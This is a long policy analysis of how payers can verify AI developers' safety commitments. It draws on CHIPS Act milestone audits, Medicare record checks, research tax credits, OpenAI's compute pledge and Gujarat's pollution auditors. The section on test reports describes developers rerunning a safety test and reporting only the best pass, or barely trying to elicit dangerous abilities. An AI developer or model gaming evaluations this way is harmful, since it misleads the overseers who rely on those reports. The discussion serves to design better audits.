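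Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, half of that would be left after running costs, and the developer would never recover sales lost to a delay. These figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company. A three-month delay then costs $1.5 billion, 15 times the whole reward in the invented deal. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.05, R + F must reach about $3.3 billion. Even with an error-free check, R + F would have to reach $1.5 billion.

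A larger penalty alone cannot solve this problem. A developer that knew it would have to delay would not sign for $100 million, whatever the penalty. It would want a reward of about $1.7 billion. A delay could cost less than this example assumes, because some customers will wait, or more if others move to a rival and stay there.

When a developer signs the deal, it usually doesn't know whether any of its models will fail the tests. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the promise to delay has an expected cost of only $150 million, so it may sign for far less than $1.7 billion. But it decides whether to keep the promise after a model has failed, when delaying would cost the full $1.5 billion. A developer can therefore sign in good faith and later find that it would make more money by breaking its word.

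Rivals make it even harder for a developer to delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. In the model, once the market is large enough, firms race even though they would on average lose by succeeding. Giving firms a way to commit themselves improves the outcome in some circumstances. A payer might therefore get more for its money by asking several developers to wait together, since each would then have less to fear from waiting.

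### Reputation, repeated deals and staff

The incentive condition describes a developer that deals with the payer once, cares only about money, and does either all of the work or none. Real developers can do just part of the work, or concentrate on whatever the verifier measures. They also have reasons outside the contract to keep their promises.

A bad reputation works like a penalty. If customers would take $50 million of business away from a developer they knew had cheated, F is $50 million even if the contract sets no fine. Arbel relies partly on this when he argues that developers would not divert safety subsidies. But customers have to hear about the failure, and they might not under an arrangement like the White House accord, in which the auditor reports to the company's own board. Bad publicity can also hurt an honest developer that failed by mistake.

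The prospect of further deals has a similar effect. In the original example, with no penalty, an honest developer expects to make $35 million. If a developer caught cheating is barred from a second deal on the same terms, it stands to lose at least that much, which is slightly more than the $33 million penalty needed to keep it honest in the first. This stops working in the last deal, when the developer has no future reward to protect. A tax credit that expires after ten years would have this weakness in its final years.

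Employees who care about safety can lower c, because they may do some of the work whether or not anyone pays for it. They can also raise p by reporting what an auditor would miss. After resigning, one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety team complained that the team had struggled for computing power. The public learned of the problem from that complaint rather than from a check. But employees who own shares in a developer also lose money when it delays a release, and may be less inclined to complain if the release goes ahead.

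## How has the US government checked the chip factories it pays for?

The US government pays companies to build chip factories, and it designed the programme to pay them as they reach milestones. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. The biggest recipients, like the leading AI developers, are large technology companies that know much more about their own work than the officials who pay them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, must regularly report on the factory awards, so outsiders can follow how the checks have gone.

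### Milestones and deadlines

Each project has its own milestones, mostly for constructing buildings, installing equipment and producing a minimum quantity. The first 40 projects had a total of 161 milestones, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), and the last is due in October 2033. The company first pays for the work itself, then submits proof that it has reached a milestone and asks for payment. The CHIPS Program Office, part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews the request before Commerce pays.

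Most of these companies can afford to wait for their award money. The awards covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital costs, with a median of 14.2 percent, so a typical company had to find about six dollars elsewhere for every award dollar. But Commerce paid 17 small businesses when it made their awards, without waiting for milestones. They received a total of about $4.8 million for chip research, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

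The factory agreements use three kinds of date:

- The anticipated completion date is when the company expects to reach a milestone. Missing it costs the company nothing.
- The due date is the last day on which the company can reach the milestone and still collect the payment for it.
- The clawback date applies to the whole project. If the company misses it, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

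Suppose a company expects to install its equipment by June 2028 and has a due date of June 2029. It still gets the full payment if it finishes in January 2029, seven months later than expected. If it finishes in July 2029, it gets nothing for that milestone but keeps what it earned for earlier ones unless it also misses the clawback date.

The gap between the first two dates protects honest companies from being failed wrongly. A new factory can take two to five years to start operating, depending on permits, construction, utility connections and equipment, and a company can fall behind without doing anything wrong. The anticipated date still helps Commerce see early which projects are slipping.

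The Commerce Department wants the United States to make 20 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030, up from none in 2022. But it mostly pays companies for buildings, equipment and production, which they largely control. The American share of world production also depends on how many factories other countries build.

### Progress by 2026

By July 2025, companies had reported completing 24 of the 161 milestones and had requested 11 payments for workforce activities such as training. Commerce had verified 18 of these 35 requests, was still reviewing the other 17, and had paid out $6 billion.

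The government had certified one project as complete, a Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) factory in Phoenix, Arizona, with a $2.9 billion award. TSMC started building it before the CHIPS Act passed. The milestone check could confirm that the factory existed, but not that TSMC built it because of the award. TSMC may already have been counting on a subsidy when it started, since Congress had authorised the programme in January 2021, more than a year before providing the money.

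Commerce tried to address additionality when it set the size of each award. It estimated how profitable a project would be without support, then worked out how much the company would need to make the investment worthwhile. This gives companies a reason to understate their expected profits. For 27 of the first 40 projects, Commerce therefore negotiated "upside sharing", under which a company that earns more than a set threshold hands over a share of the excess. The median share was 22 percent. Nobody can verify a profit forecast at signing, but Commerce can later compare it with actual profits.

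But the thresholds are well above the projected profits, and Commerce doesn't generally expect to collect anything. A company that moderately understated its profits would probably never have to pay. By April 2026, Commerce had also removed the sharing agreements for two projects and revised a third.

The programme had grown to 49 projects at 24 companies by July 2026. By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or about 42 percent of the $31.2 billion in direct funding it had awarded. (GAO also gives totals of $31.5 billion in its summary and $31.7 billion for July.) But Intel received $7.865 billion of the $13.1 billion, mostly under special terms that did not depend on milestones. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid out about 22 percent of the funding it had awarded.

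GAO's count of milestones excludes Intel. It found that Commerce had paid 11 other companies for 24 completed milestones. The companies had reached about half of these by the anticipated dates. Four of the 24 had no due date, and the companies reached the other 20 by their due dates. Companies can therefore be behind schedule without having missed a deadline that matters.

Another 125 milestones were still in progress. Nine of these were past their anticipated dates, but none had reached its due date. The results so far are encouraging about the companies but provide little evidence of how strict Commerce would be, because no company has yet missed a due date and still asked for the money.

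Commerce can also agree to move the deadlines. One company negotiated later deadlines of all three kinds and now expects to finish two projects two years later than it first agreed. It told GAO it wanted to add a third project elsewhere that could start operating sooner. The change may well have been a good trade for the government, but a count of missed deadlines would not include this delay, because the company is now working to the new dates.

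### Who checks the proof?

Before it made the awards, Commerce visited sites, interviewed potential customers, analysed market data and sometimes hired consultants to examine construction plans or tax compliance. It also looked at whether parent companies were likely to support the projects.

Much less is public about how the government checks completed milestones. GAO reports that the CHIPS Program Office reviews companies' proof, but GAO does not describe what counts as proof or whether anyone visits the factory to confirm it. The office appears to look at costs. Of the 24 milestone payments, 18 matched the amounts in the agreements, one was $9 million higher, and five were lower by an average of $15.4 million. Commerce adjusted some payments because the company's costs differed from the forecast, which the agreements allow.

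Commerce's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), provides a second layer of oversight. The OIG's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs* explains that the law requires the office to assess whether recipients use the money properly and keep their promises to workers and communities. By December 2025, the OIG had published two reports on the factory programme, one on its status and the other on its hiring. Neither subject required testing a company's proof. The OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) listed overseeing CHIPS money among the department's most serious challenges and reported that NIST's move to a new grants management system had slipped from 2023 to 2026.

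A separate GAO report, *Federal Awards* (2025), compares the written anti-fraud procedures of five federal programmes with nine requirements and good practices, such as assessing each programme's risks and having a team responsible for preventing fraud. The CHIPS programme met eight of the nine, and three of the other four programmes met fewer. But GAO did not test whether the procedures worked. For several practices it relied on documents about pre-award risks, so a good score is only weak evidence about the checks made after the awards.

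Federal rules require agencies to consider recovery audits, which search financial records for overpayments, for any programme that spends at least $1 million a year. The Commerce Department had not done so for this programme. Its officials told GAO they thought such audits took place only after someone had found fraud. They also said they had not identified any overpayments, but this is not very reassuring without a systematic search.

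GAO recommended that Commerce document its consideration of recovery audits, which search for overpayments. Commerce disagreed at first, saying that it already considered them periodically and had found nowhere they would be worth the cost. According to the web page for GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025), Commerce reported in June 2026 that it had documented its decision not to use them. It considered them premature, not worth the cost, and redundant with existing controls, and planned to reconsider every year. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although nobody had searched for overpayments as a result.

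### Intel's new terms

Intel had the largest direct award, $7.865 billion. It covered three projects in Arizona, one each in New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, and some workforce training. Like every other company, Intel originally had to reach milestones on each project.

In August 2025, Commerce and Intel amended the agreement to remove every milestone Intel had not yet reached and to count its projects as complete once it had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Commerce found that Intel had already spent that much, so it considered all six projects complete on the day of the amendment. Intel also no longer had to report progress on the removed milestones.

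Under the original agreement, which paid Intel for results, a verifier would have had to find out whether a building was finished, whether the equipment worked and how much the factory was producing. The amended agreement pays for resources spent, so a verifier needs only invoices and accounts. The entirely new factory in Ohio, for example, counts as complete whether or not it has made a chip.

The spending requirement was also low compared with the size of the projects. The most generous award in the programme covered only 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital costs, so Intel could have matched its award by spending at most about two-fifths of what it had planned to. The money presumably went to real construction, but Intel could have met the requirement without finishing the factories.

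In return, the government received 9.9 percent of Intel's shares, worth $8.9 billion at the time. By 15 July 2026 they were worth about $44.6 billion. This exchange is the only reason GAO reports for removing the milestones.

Taxpayers did very well out of the Intel shares, but benefiting from the company's success doesn't remove the government's need for milestones. Congress provided the money to get factories built in the United States, and Intel could become more valuable by cancelling a factory that would have lost money. The share price can't replace progress reports either, because it also reflects everything else the company does.

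Commerce probably didn't have to choose between shares and milestones. It has taken shares or the right to buy them from several other recipients, and GAO describes Intel's terms as unique. Commerce could also have stopped tying payment to the milestones but still required Intel to report on them, so that the government would at least know what happened to the factories.

### How renegotiation removes a check

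A good check produces a finding that the payer, the public or a court can act on when a recipient breaks a commitment. But if the payer and recipient agree to drop the commitment, there is no breach to find. Those who wanted the original work done but had no say in the amendment lose out, which in Intel's case means Congress and the public. They know about Intel's new terms partly because Congress had told GAO to keep reporting on the programme.

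Renegotiation is common, and much of it is sensible. Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. One of them wanted to move its project to a different site in the same state, and holding it to the original one would probably have helped nobody.

Nine companies amended the terms of their workforce activities. The amendments dropped requirements to provide childcare for employees and gave companies more freedom to move money between activities, but also specified when they should submit progress reports. Excluding Intel, Commerce changed workforce terms more often than construction deadlines, which it changed for only two companies. The reason is unclear, but a payer may find it easier to give up a promise when people outside the factory can't see whether the recipient kept it.

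A useful test of an amendment is whether someone could still find the new commitment unmet. The company that moved its deadlines back by two years can still miss the new ones, but Intel had already met its new spending requirement when the amendment took effect.

The prospect of renegotiation also weakens a recipient's incentive to do the promised work. Catching a breach deters a recipient only if the payer acts on it, so a recipient that expects to renegotiate has less to fear from being caught. Renegotiation is most likely when the recipient is important to the payer, as Intel was, or when the commitment turns out to be expensive. An AI developer that had to delay a model at a cost of $1.5 billion, as in the earlier example, would have a strong reason to ask for new terms. If the government agreed to accept shares instead of the delay, the developer could release the model without breaking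 any promise.

A payer could make this harder by publishing each amendment with its reasons, or by requiring the consent of someone outside the deal. Either rule would also slow harmless changes, so it might make sense to apply it only to amendments that remove a condition for payment.

### When the payer changes its mind

Recipients also have to worry that the payer might not keep its side of the deal. Commerce has cancelled about $7.8 billion of awards from the $11 billion Congress provided for chip research. GAO does not attribute any of these cancellations to a missed milestone.

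Most of the money, $7.4 billion, was for Natcast, a nonprofit that ran a new national research centre. In August 2025, Commerce told Natcast that its creation had violated federal law and that their agreement was therefore void. Natcast laid off all its staff and closed the following month. Commerce got back most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. Officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to the centre to match the current administration's priorities. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning time were lost because of the change.

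Commerce also ended a $285 million award for a research institute in December 2025 because it did not fit those priorities. The institute's operator laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

A third case is more troubling for anyone designing milestone payments, because the government did not pay for all the milestones a recipient completed. In January 2025, Commerce awarded $100 million each to three organisations for research on advanced packaging, which connects chips to one another. It paid one of them about $11.3 million for milestones completed by April. The recipient completed more milestones between May 2025 and February 2026, but Commerce did not pay for them, and the recipient stopped work. In July 2026, officials were still deciding whether to continue, amend or cancel the award. Commerce had terminated one of the other two awards in April, before paying anything.

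Milestone payments protect the payer from a recipient that takes the money and does nothing. They also put the recipient at risk, because it has already spent its own money by the time it asks for payment. A large chipmaker can bear this risk more easily than a small research group.

The risk of cancellation weakens incentives even for recipients that can afford it. In the earlier example where the government gave every developer the better audit, a developer that cheated could expect to lose $75 million more than an honest one, so the $60 million of work was worth doing.

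Now suppose there is a one in four chance that the government will cancel the deal after the work is due, whether or not the developer did it. Cheating then costs an average of only three-quarters of $75 million, or about $56 million, so the developer would do better to skip the work. The incentive here fails once the chance of cancellation exceeds one in five. A more accurate audit would help a little, but the government could solve the problem more directly by making the payment hard to cancel once the developer has proved that it did the work.

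### Why factories are easier to check than most things

A half-built factory is hard to pass off as a finished one. It stays in the same place for years, and many outsiders see it, including builders, equipment suppliers and neighbours. An inspector who arrives six months late can still examine it, whereas much AI safety work leaves nothing comparable to inspect.

Officials can also count a factory's output and compare it with the required minimum. They can check that count against the company's sales and its customers' orders. They don't have to argue about what counts as a chip, as they might about what counts as safety research.

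It also helps that a single payer, Commerce, writes the milestones, reviews the proof and holds the money, so a company knows what it has to show and to whom. But this also let Commerce drop Intel's remaining milestones without convincing an independent verifier that the factories were finished.

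## What can a developer's own records prove?

Safety research produces no building that an inspector could visit, so a payer mostly has to rely on records. The developer writes most of them: signed statements, accounts, time sheets, computing logs, test reports and public documents. Any of these records can mislead a payer, even if it is accurate.

### Signed statements

A signed statement establishes who made a claim and when. This helps the payer hold someone responsible if the claim turns out to be false. But the statement alone gives the payer little reason to believe the claim.

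The US government relied on such statements when it paid doctors to adopt electronic health records. Under a 2009 law, Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older people, rewarded doctors and some other health professionals for "meaningful use" of certified software. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years. To claim the money, doctors entered figures on a government website and attested that they met the requirements. These included single actions, such as reviewing the security of patient data, and minimum percentages, such as sending more than 40 percent of eligible prescriptions electronically.

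The health department's inspector general later checked a sample of these claims. HHS OIG's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017) covers $6.1 billion that Medicare paid to 250,470 professionals between May 2011 and June 2014. The auditors picked 100 of the professionals at random and asked for the documents behind their claims. Fourteen, who had received $291,222, failed the check. From these results, the auditors estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid out $729 million, or about 12 percent of the total. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few failures, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $402 million to $1,056 million.

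Twelve of the 14 failed because they could not produce the right documents. Six had no security assessment, four could not show that they had generated a list of patients with a particular condition, and three lacked data on patient visits. One doctor had more than one of these gaps. The records of the other two showed that they had not met the requirements. One had used 90 days of data instead of a full year, and the other had held fewer than 20 percent of his patient visits at places with certified software, though the rules required at least half.

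The audit therefore does not show how many doctors claimed money for work they hadn't done. The rules told doctors to keep their documents for six years, so Medicare could treat a missing document as a failure. But a doctor who pressed a button in 2012 to list her diabetic patients may simply not have saved the list. A missing security assessment is more suspicious, because the assessment would normally produce a document. If all 12 had done the work, scaling up the remaining two failures would give about $94 million instead of $729 million. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the total depends heavily on how auditors treat missing documents.

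The inspector general blamed both the doctors' record-keeping and the government's minimal checks. The agency that runs Medicare replied that it already audited the claims it considered risky, but the inspector general found that these audits were missing the kinds of error in the sample. Targeted audits may catch more cheats for the same money, but only a random sample can show how common errors are among claims that nobody suspects.

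The agency also pointed to the programme's results. Only 17 percent of physicians used advanced electronic records in 2008. By 2013, more than half of eligible professionals had demonstrated meaningful use and received a payment. The programme may well have caused much of this increase, but the 2013 figure is based largely on the same signed statements that the auditors were questioning.

Comparing two sets of records can find errors that sampling would miss. The auditors looked at every professional who had switched between Medicare's programme and a similar one under Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. They found 471 payments at the wrong rate, worth $2.3 million. A payer could similarly compare a developer's test reports with its public releases. This only finds errors that make the two sets of records disagree.

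Hospitals also received payments under Medicaid, and many miscalculated how much they were due. According to HHS OIG (2019), 17 earlier audits found that these errors had led states to overpay hospitals by $66.7 million. A hospital could have used its software exactly as promised and still received too much. If a developer's reward depends on how much it spends, the payer has to check how the reward was calculated as well as whether the developer did the work.

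A payer that wants to rely on signed statements should agree with the developer in advance on which documents must support each one. An honest developer then knows what to save, and the payer can act on a missing document without proving that the developer skipped the work.

### Accounts and time sheets

A developer's accounts show how much it spent and who received the money. They are hard to falsify on a large scale because suppliers, employees and tax authorities hold matching records. But they don't show how the developer used what it bought, because the same chips can be used both to train a more powerful model and to test it for dangerous behaviour.

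Internal prices can also make a developer's accounts misleading. A developer that owns its chips decides how much to charge its safety team for using them. If it raises the charge from $2 an hour to $4, the team's recorded spending on computing doubles without any extra research. The payer can avoid this by counting chip-hours, or by accepting only the chips' actual cost as spending.

Time sheets connect salaries to projects. They show that someone recorded hours under a project's name. They are less reliable if employees fill them in months later from memory, or if a manager chooses the project names with the reward in mind.

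Tax authorities already deal with these problems when companies claim credits for ordinary research. Section 41 of the US tax code lets companies claim for wages, supplies, rented computers and part of what they pay outside researchers. The work must try to resolve a technical uncertainty, and at least 80 percent of the research activities must be part of a process of experimentation. The regulations require records detailed enough to support the claim but let the company choose what form they take.

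This freedom can hurt a company that keeps poor records. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the denial of a shipbuilder's research credit because the company had not shown what share of its employees' work was experimentation. Like some of the doctors who failed the Medicare audit, the shipbuilder may have done enough qualifying work without being able to prove it. A developer claiming a credit for safety research would have to show the same thing, and also that the research was about safety.

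### Which research counts as safety research?

Much safety research also makes models more capable or easier to sell. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the 20 percent pledge, names reinforcement learning from human feedback as a current technique for aligning AI. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate more highly. This can make the model less willing to help criminals, but it also makes the model a better product. The new team's goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and such a system could probably do other AI research too. Two honest managers filling in time sheets for the same work could therefore record very different numbers of hours as safety research.

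Test scores don't prove that a developer kept its commitments. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, with their general ability, measured by ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The more capable models also scored better on many of the safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting such gains in general ability as progress on safety. The models in the study are now old and its exact correlations may no longer hold, but Arbel still reported the same overlap in April 2026.

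An examiner could use the same method to judge a claim. Suppose a developer reports that its safety research raised a model's truthfulness score from 60 to 72. If other models typically gain 11 points when their general ability improves as much as this model's did, only about one point can be credited to the safety research. The public still benefits from the other 11 points, but the payer would probably have got them without paying.

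Developers also spend heavily on safety practices that aren't research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's own estimate of how much computing power its new monitoring uses. Running an established monitoring system isn't research, and a developer that counted it as research could claim to devote a large share of its computing to research without producing any new findings. If monitoring added 20 percent to all of a developer's computing, it would make up one-sixth of the new total, or about 17 percent.

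An examiner can learn more from documents that researchers wrote before they knew their results. A project plan might state which danger the research addresses and what result would count as success. The examiner could compare the plan with the final report and find out whether product teams used the results. The plan is weaker evidence if the developer wrote it only after applying for the reward.

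For work with a mixed purpose, the contract could count a fixed fraction of the cost, say half. The fraction would be arbitrary, but it would leave less to argue about. A stricter payer could reward only work with little commercial value, such as attempts to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. This would reduce false passes and make it more likely that the reward paid for work the developer would not otherwise have done. But it would exclude some of the most useful safety research because that research also improves the product.

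### Comparing this year with last year

Even when safety research is genuine and well documented, the developer might have done it without a reward. The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to account for this by using last year's spending as a baseline for what the developer would have spent this year without the credit.

A developer can defeat this rule by relabelling existing work. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on safety research and $900 million on other research, and has no plans to change either. When the credit begins, it reclassifies a $10 million project on instruction-following as safety research. Its recorded safety spending rises to $110 million. A 25 percent credit on the increase would pay it $2.5 million for no new work. If the increase made all its safety spending eligible, a 25 percent credit would pay it $27.5 million.

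To keep collecting the credit, the developer would have to relabel more work each year, which would give an examiner more chances to notice. The examiner can also apply this year's definition to last year's spending. If the $10 million project counts in both years, the increase disappears. The ordinary US research credit has such a consistency rule. But for the first year of a safety credit, the examiner would need detailed records from a time when the developer had no tax reason to separate safety research from other work.

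A developer can also defeat the rule by spending less in the first year, as in the earlier example of the developer that spent $50 million and then $150 million instead of $100 million in both years. Using the average of the previous three years as the baseline would help, though the developer would still profit from the delay. For the $150 million year, the baseline would rise from $50 million to about $83 million, and a credit on the increase alone would fall from $25 million to about $17 million.

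The trick works because the credit pays for increases but charges nothing for decreases. One version of the ordinary US research credit largely avoids this by setting a lower baseline. It pays 14 percent of spending above half the company's average over the previous three years. A company that steadily spends $100 million a year collects $7 million a year, or $35 million over five years. If it moves $50 million of spending from the first year to the second, it collects nothing in the first year, about $15.2 million in the second, $7 million in each of the next two and about $5.8 million in the fifth. The total is still $35 million, so moving the spending changes only when the company receives the money.

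Under this design, the government pays for a lot of research that would have happened anyway. A strict baseline is better at limiting payment to additional research if developers report honestly and don't plan around it, but it also gives them more reason to misreport and to plan around it.

### Computing logs and OpenAI's 20 percent

Developers' scheduling software records which account used which chips and for how long. These logs are usually more precise than time sheets because they don't rely on anyone's memory. They establish how much computing power a team's account used. But a person decides which jobs to run under that account, and the parties to a contract have to specify how much use is enough.

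OpenAI's 2023 pledge shows how much can depend on the wording. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, over the next four years. Many people understood this as a promise to the new Superalignment team, which the announcement presented as OpenAI's main research effort on the problem. But the announcement also said that many other teams would contribute.

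*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what happened, based on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its managers routinely refused the team's requests for more in between. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

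His sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised OpenAI. (The company said it had never enforced this and was changing the agreements.) But Saunders (2024), who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, told the Senate under his own name that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Together with the public complaint by one of those leaders, his testimony makes a shortage hard to doubt, though none of these accounts gives a measured amount.

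Arbel's figure of 1 to 2 percent is more precise, but he does not say what it is a share of or which period it covers. Kahn's article also uses the phrase "1% or 2%", but only as an example of a possible schedule. One source in the article said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Kahn's article does not give the team's actual share, though Arbel may have had another source for it.

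In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking on the pledge and, if it did not plan to dedicate 20 percent, what the real percentage was. OpenAI answered that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. It described the period as "multi-year" and did not say how much computing power it had used so far. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", omitting that it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023.

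These differences can change the verdict. In an invented example, a developer has secured 100,000 chips when it makes the same pledge. Over the next year, its main safety team uses 2,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year) and its other safety teams use 10,000. The developer also buys more chips, so it has an average of 200,000 during the year. These figures are not estimates for OpenAI. Everyone accepts the logs, but people disagree about what the developer promised.

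| What the pledge means | Chip-years due in the first year | Share delivered, counting one team | Share delivered, counting all safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original capacity each year | 20,000 | 10% | 60% |
| 5% of the original capacity each year | 5,000 | 40% | 240% |
| 1% of the original capacity for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 200% | 1,200% |
| 20% of current capacity each year | 40,000 | 5% | 30% |

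The developer has delivered anything from a twentieth of what it owed to 12 times as much.

A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share as a company grows. If the developer doubled its capacity every year, 20,000 chips would be 20 percent of the total at the start but only 2.5 percent three years later. It could keep the narrow version of its promise and still use nearly all its new chips for other things. So finding that a safety team received 2 percent of a company's current computing power would not by itself prove a breach.

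If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team what most readers of the announcement would have expected. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the literal promise, because other teams' work may count and the four years do not end until July 2027. A contract could have prevented most of this uncertainty by stating how many chip-hours were due each quarter, which projects counted, and who could inspect the logs. But nobody paid for the pledge, so no payer could insist on such terms.

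### Test reports

A test report shows what score the developer recorded for a particular model. Others can check that score only if they have the raw outputs, the model version and the test settings.

Even a true report can mislead the payer if the developer runs a test several times and submits only the best result, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 30 percent chance of passing a safety test on any one run, ten runs give the developer a 97 percent chance of at least one pass. To prevent this, the contract could require the developer to report every run. Each run uses computing power, so the payer could compare the reports with the computing logs and ask about any test job that has no report.

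A developer testing whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, often has to try different instructions and tools before the model succeeds. If the developer hardly tries, it can truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability, even if the model has one. The report should therefore describe what the testers tried and how long they spent on it.

The payer may also worry that the developer changed a report later. To guard against this, the developer can send the payer a digital fingerprint of each file when it creates the file. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file's contents, and even a small edit produces a different code. When the payer later receives the file, it can recalculate the code to confirm that the file has not changed. This does not show that the report was true when it was written.

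### Public disclosures

Anyone can check a company's public documents, and the company risks embarrassment if they are false. These documents show what the company was willing to say about itself. They cover less than its internal records do, and the company usually chooses what to leave out.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider can learn from such documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments on matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The researchers used the commitments' wording to create 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each one. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

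The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. Apple signed about a year after most of the others, so it had less time to publish anything.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9 percent. The higher figure must be a mistake, because with 11 zeros and no full marks the average could not exceed 21 percent.

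Those 11 companies may still have protected their weights well, because a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public proof. The companies had promised to publish information for just one of the eight commitments, and it wasn't the one on protecting weights. They also had a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since doing so could help a thief.

A company's failure to publish proof is stronger evidence against it when most companies with good security would have published. Suppose that half of all companies protect their weights properly, that 30 percent of these publish proof, and that all the other companies publish nothing. Out of 100 companies, 85 are silent and 35 of those have good security, so silence should lower the payer's confidence in a company only slightly, from 50 percent to 41 percent. But if 90 percent of the companies with good security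 published proof, only 5 of the 55 silent ones would have it, and the payer's confidence should fall to 9 percent. Such a high publication rate is more plausible for subjects that companies like to talk about. For instance, all 16 companies published information about what their models could do.

A high score doesn't prove good behaviour either. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them got those marks only because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

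This method can miss problems reported in the press, as OpenAI's result shows. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, even though its safety researchers were complaining during the period the study covered that they lacked computing power. The study excluded press reports, so those complaints could not affect the score. OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which required public evidence that the teams had adequate resources or authority.

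The commitments' vague wording made scoring harder. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they disagreed on almost a quarter of them before the whole group settled the differences. A developer and a payer will probably disagree more often than the researchers did, because they have money at stake.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be enough to show they were kept, and that companies report after a period such as six months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

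A payer can also make the report a condition of the reward. If the developer publishes nothing by the deadline, it has broken its commitment to report, even if its security is excellent. For practices too sensitive to publish, the contract can require the developer to show its evidence privately to the payer or an auditor.

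## Do independent audits find what self-reports hide?

A developer that writes its own records also decides what to leave out of them. An outside auditor should help, as long as the auditor can see enough and has no reason to please the developer. The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured how truthfully those auditors reported.

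### What an auditor does

Under commitment (b) in the invented deal, the developer runs named tests on every model before release. An auditor first turns this into a claim that evidence could contradict, such as "the developer ran all four tests on the final version of each of the 12 models it released this year, before the release date". The auditor also has to confirm that there were only 12 releases, since the developer may have left some off the list.

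The auditor can check all 12 models or only a sample. Suppose the developer skipped the tests on three of the 12. An auditor who picks four models at random has about a 25 percent chance of missing all three, and one who picks six has a 9 percent chance. With so few releases, checking them all would probably be worthwhile. If the auditor uses a sample, the developer should have no say in which models are picked.

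The auditor then collects evidence, preferably from the computers that ran the tests rather than from copies the developer prepared. A second source helps confirm it. Computing logs should show a job at the time given in the test report, and a rerun of the test should produce a similar score. Employees who ran the tests may also remember running out of time.

Finally, the auditor states how confident it is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors in other industries offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Limited assurance roughly means that the auditor noticed nothing wrong, while reasonable assurance means that it looked hard enough to say the claim is probably right. A payer that doesn't know the difference may mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

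### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify those that filed false reports. But factories could choose their auditors, so an auditor gained business by being lenient. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably reported some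 measurements they never took.

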